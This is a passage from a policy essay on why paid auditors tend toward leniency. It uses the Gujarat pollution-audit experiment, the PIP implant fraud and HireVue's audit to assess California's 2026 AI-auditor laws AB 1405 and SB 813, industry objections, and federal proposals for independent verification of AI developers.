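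But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the regulator's help. The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of them selected at random for the new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings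 best matched the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, engineers re-checked plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of their readings as between three quarters of the limit and the limit, where a plant appears to comply without looking suspiciously clean, while 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

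Under the new system, the share of false readings was about 5%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement wasn't simply due to more honest auditors joining the new system. These auditors changed their behaviour when their incentives changed, even though some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

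The plants also polluted less. Their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, because Gujarat's regulator punishes the worst polluters most severely. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the sample. Honest reports might have had much less effect if the regulator had ignored them.

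Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, an assigned auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, an assigned auditor would still have a reason to invent them.

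The results may not apply to other industries, as Duflo and colleagues acknowledge. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so two competent people who test the same chimney should get similar readings. Some AI audits are like this. An engineer could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same data, provided the vendor had kept the version the auditor examined. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a video platform had properly assessed the risks to children, so a different second opinion wouldn't show that the first auditor had been lenient. Gujarat also had at least 34 audit firms in each year of the experiment. Random assignment would achieve less among three or four frontier AI specialists who all know the same few developers.

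### Breast implants with a CE mark

Certifiers can also fail without reporting false readings themselves. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold CE-marked breast implants. For years, PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, but they announced every visit, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

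TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. A German patient argued in court that the inspectors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, unless they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim, but French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

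Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep it as a client. But manufacturers could choose among notified bodies, and one that insisted on surprise visits when its rivals didn't would probably have lost customers. EU law has since removed this disadvantage by requiring every notified body for medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. For AI, the equivalent of an unannounced visit would be an anonymous test of the live product.

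### HireVue and audit-washing

HireVue's software assesses job applicants from recorded video interviews. Critics objected particularly to its analysis of applicants' faces, which the company announced in January 2021 that it had stopped. HireVue also publicised an audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, as evidence that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

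Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and disagreed. In *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021), he wrote that it covered only one use of the software. It hadn't examined the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance, the features critics had complained about.

Engler mainly objected to how HireVue described the audit. An auditor can give an honest answer to a narrow question, and the client can then advertise it as the answer to a much broader one. The client often decides both what the auditor examines and what the public sees. An auditor who publicly corrects the client's advertising risks losing the next contract.

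This is a form of "audit-washing", which means using an audit to make a company or product look more trustworthy than the evidence justifies. A company can also do it by hiring an undemanding auditor or publishing only favourable results, as some employers in New York may have done. Stricter rules on auditors' independence would help with undemanding auditors, but wouldn't stop a company from choosing a narrow scope or hiding a bad report.

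For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who audit algorithms or do closely related work, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Like Mökander, they thought vague definitions made companies' claims about audits hard to verify. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and a formal way to evaluate auditors.

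They were more cautious about accreditation, which they suggested only as a possibility. This caution seems sensible, because strict licensing could exclude academics and journalists, who have found many of the best-known faults in AI systems without a licence.

### Seven ways to change the incentive

Policymakers can try to make leniency less profitable or more dangerous. The table compares seven ways of doing so.

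| Remedy | How it changes the incentive | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An incompetent or biased auditor can lose recognition | The client can choose the most lenient accredited auditor |
| Public register | Outsiders can identify auditors and report misconduct | A lenient auditor can still attract clients |
| Assigned auditors | Leniency no longer wins business | The client can offer a bribe or a future job |
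| Pooled fees | The client can't reward or punish the auditor through the fee | Whoever controls the fund can set fees too low for proper work |
| Re-audits | A false report is more likely to be discovered | Judgements are harder to re-check than measurements |
| Liability | A careless auditor may have to compensate victims | Victims must discover the harm and prove its cause |
| Standards board | A board can inspect auditors, fine them and ban them | The client usually still chooses and pays |

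Most existing rules, including ISO/IEC 42006, concern competence and obvious conflicts of interest. They can exclude unqualified firms without giving the qualified ones a reason to be strict.

A register would be more useful if it included results. Suppose two thirds of hiring tools pass their audits, but one auditor has passed 20 tools in a row. If that auditor's clients and standards were typical, the chance of this would be (2/3)²⁰, or about one in 3,300. Its clients might have better tools, so the record wouldn't prove leniency, but a regulator could use it to decide which auditors to examine first.

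Re-audits most directly change an auditor's incentive to lie. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a re-check that always detected false reports would raise the expected cost of lying to $100,000, twice what the firm would lose by being honest. Re-audits also let companies keep an auditor who already knows their systems, which assigning auditors does not. But the penalty must be larger than the value of the client, so re-audits alone wouldn't deter a firm with only one client.

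Liability works in a similar way, with courts doing the checking. But auditors can protect themselves by examining less or by filling their reports with disclaimers.

In American financial auditing, a standards board oversees auditors, but the companies they audit still pay them. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put auditors of public companies under this non-profit board, which decides who may do the work, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

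### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws about AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. The laws place requirements on auditors but do not require any company to have an audit, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to "California's new audit requirements".

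AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The bill's text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A newspaper that tests a chatbot with its own questions probably wouldn't need to register, because it examines outputs rather than controls. It is less clear whether a company's internal auditors would, because the law defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party but applies the ban to any "person".

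The agency doesn't test auditors' competence before registering them. Auditors submit their contact details, any certifications they hold, a list of the California laws they work under, and a description of their methods, which can leave out trade secrets. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditors. The register doesn't have to show whom they have audited or what they found, so nobody could use it to identify an auditor who passes every client.

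The law does set rules for the audits themselves. Auditors can't evaluate their own work or accept an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee doesn't count as such an interest. They also can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was a client employee with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. The report must state what the auditor couldn't examine and any serious gaps in access. But the auditor has to give the report only to the client, which could still advertise a narrow audit as a broad one.

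The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version that banned auditors from working for a client within 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a large AI developer could therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job there once the audit ends.

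Licensed accountants and their firms can follow their profession's rules instead of the law's detailed rules on reports and independence. This avoids duplication, since a state board already supervises accountants and can discipline them. But the profession's rules were written for accountants, and the EU's platform audits suggest that a large accounting firm can follow professional standards and still give no assurance on the algorithms.

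Enforcement depends mainly on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the register, and auditors can't punish employees who do so. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. The law doesn't require the agency to repeat any audits. Relying on complaints worked badly in New York, and under this law the people best placed to complain are often the auditor's own staff and the client, which has little reason to report an auditor for being too lenient.

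The register may also be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a university group or a small specialist firm. The law only requires that fees not exceed the reasonable cost, so the state could charge less and pay the difference.

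### From certified models to designated auditors

An early draft of SB 813, from March 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured somebody, its developer could have used the certificate as a complete defence to a claim for damages, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

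The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family couldn't have won damages from the company or the developer, because neither had intended the death. Companies would have had a reason not to look for faults in a certified product, since they could more easily show that any harm was unintentional if they didn't know about the faults.

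The committee also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers would be tempted to lower their standards to win clients. The certificate would have been worth far more than a good reputation, giving developers an even stronger reason to find a lenient certifier. Each certifier would have audited its own independence. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations were qualified.

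Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulators, and that independent experts could update safety standards faster. They also said the certifiers would remain accountable to the government. But the attorney general couldn't have changed a certifier's plan, and would have had to designate at least one.

In April 2025, the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the legal protection so that a certificate would create a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could try to disprove. By July 2026, the bill no longer provided for certificates. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version in which a seven-member state commission would write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding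 one for safety, which specially designated auditors would apply. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards.

The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps the designated auditors but now calls them independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply, what criteria they must meet, and how it will suspend or remove them. It must consider their expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Once designated, they must report every year on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence.

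An IVO can charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. This prevents a developer from offering $200,000 for a favourable report and nothing for a critical one, but the developer can still respond to a critical report by hiring a different IVO the following year. The agency could address this in its criteria, for instance by limiting how much of an IVO's income can come from one client or by requiring contracts that last several years.

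SB 813 states that it doesn't endorse any AI system or require anyone to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". In the self-driving case, the company could show the court its audit, and the family could answer with evidence that the company knew about the faults.

A designation is therefore worth much less to a developer than the original certificate would have been. That weakens the race to the bottom, but it also gives developers less reason to hire an IVO. The designation will probably matter most if later laws require audits and specify who can do them.

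### The software industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the alliance's concern that California would create its own system while national and international standards were still developing. The alliance's members include Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, although OpenAI supported both bills, as Xinhua also reports.

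In a letter about SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026) argued that the state shouldn't designate auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit and what the auditor should examine. The year before, it had objected to AB 1405's mandatory audits of private companies, partly because there was no robust framework for auditors' conduct. If the state accepted both objections, it could neither require audits nor write rules for auditors, because each would have to wait for the other. Supporters of the laws wanted to start with the auditors. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, accepted that people would enter the new profession anyway, but thought a register would help companies find them.

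The alliance proposes using existing international standards and accreditation instead. This would spare auditors from meeting different criteria in every state, and SB 813 does tell the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. But accreditation wouldn't change who chooses and pays the auditor. The alliance also recommends that companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems. That would avoid the problem of lenient auditors, but only because no outside auditor would examine those systems.

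Its criticism of the criteria for IVOs is more convincing. SB 813 doesn't require applicants to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently tested methods. But customers and courts might treat a state designation as proof of quality, despite the official notice that the state endorses no system. The agency can still add such requirements before 2028, but if it doesn't, the designation could itself become a means of audit-washing.

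The alliance also fears that the clause about lawsuits will make voluntary audits compulsory in practice. If a court considers one company's audit, a jury may wonder why another company didn't have one. The alliance wanted the law to say that the absence of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. SB 813 says only that failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability. But California's trial lawyers pointed out during the debate on the 2025 draft that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards, so the clause may change less than the alliance expects.

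### Other states and Congress

Among other states, Virginia has chosen to study the subject, Connecticut has a pilot programme, and an Ohio bill would create IVOs there. TechNet, another trade association, warned California's legislators that companies could face conflicting definitions of good practice in different states.

A federal law could avoid this. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. The Illinois auditors don't have to judge adequacy. The Center would receive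 the results and could refer cases to the attorney general and suspend or revoke an IVO's licence.

The draft would give IVOs more to lose by being lenient, especially since the Center could compare their reports. But developers would still hire them. In a policy proposal the same month, Anthropic suggested paying evaluators through government funding or a common pool, so that none would depend on a particular developer. It also proposed that evaluators should be largely free to publish their concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review. In Gujarat, central payment came with random assignment and unannounced re-checks. A pool that let each developer choose its evaluator would still favour lenient evaluators, because they would get more of the work.
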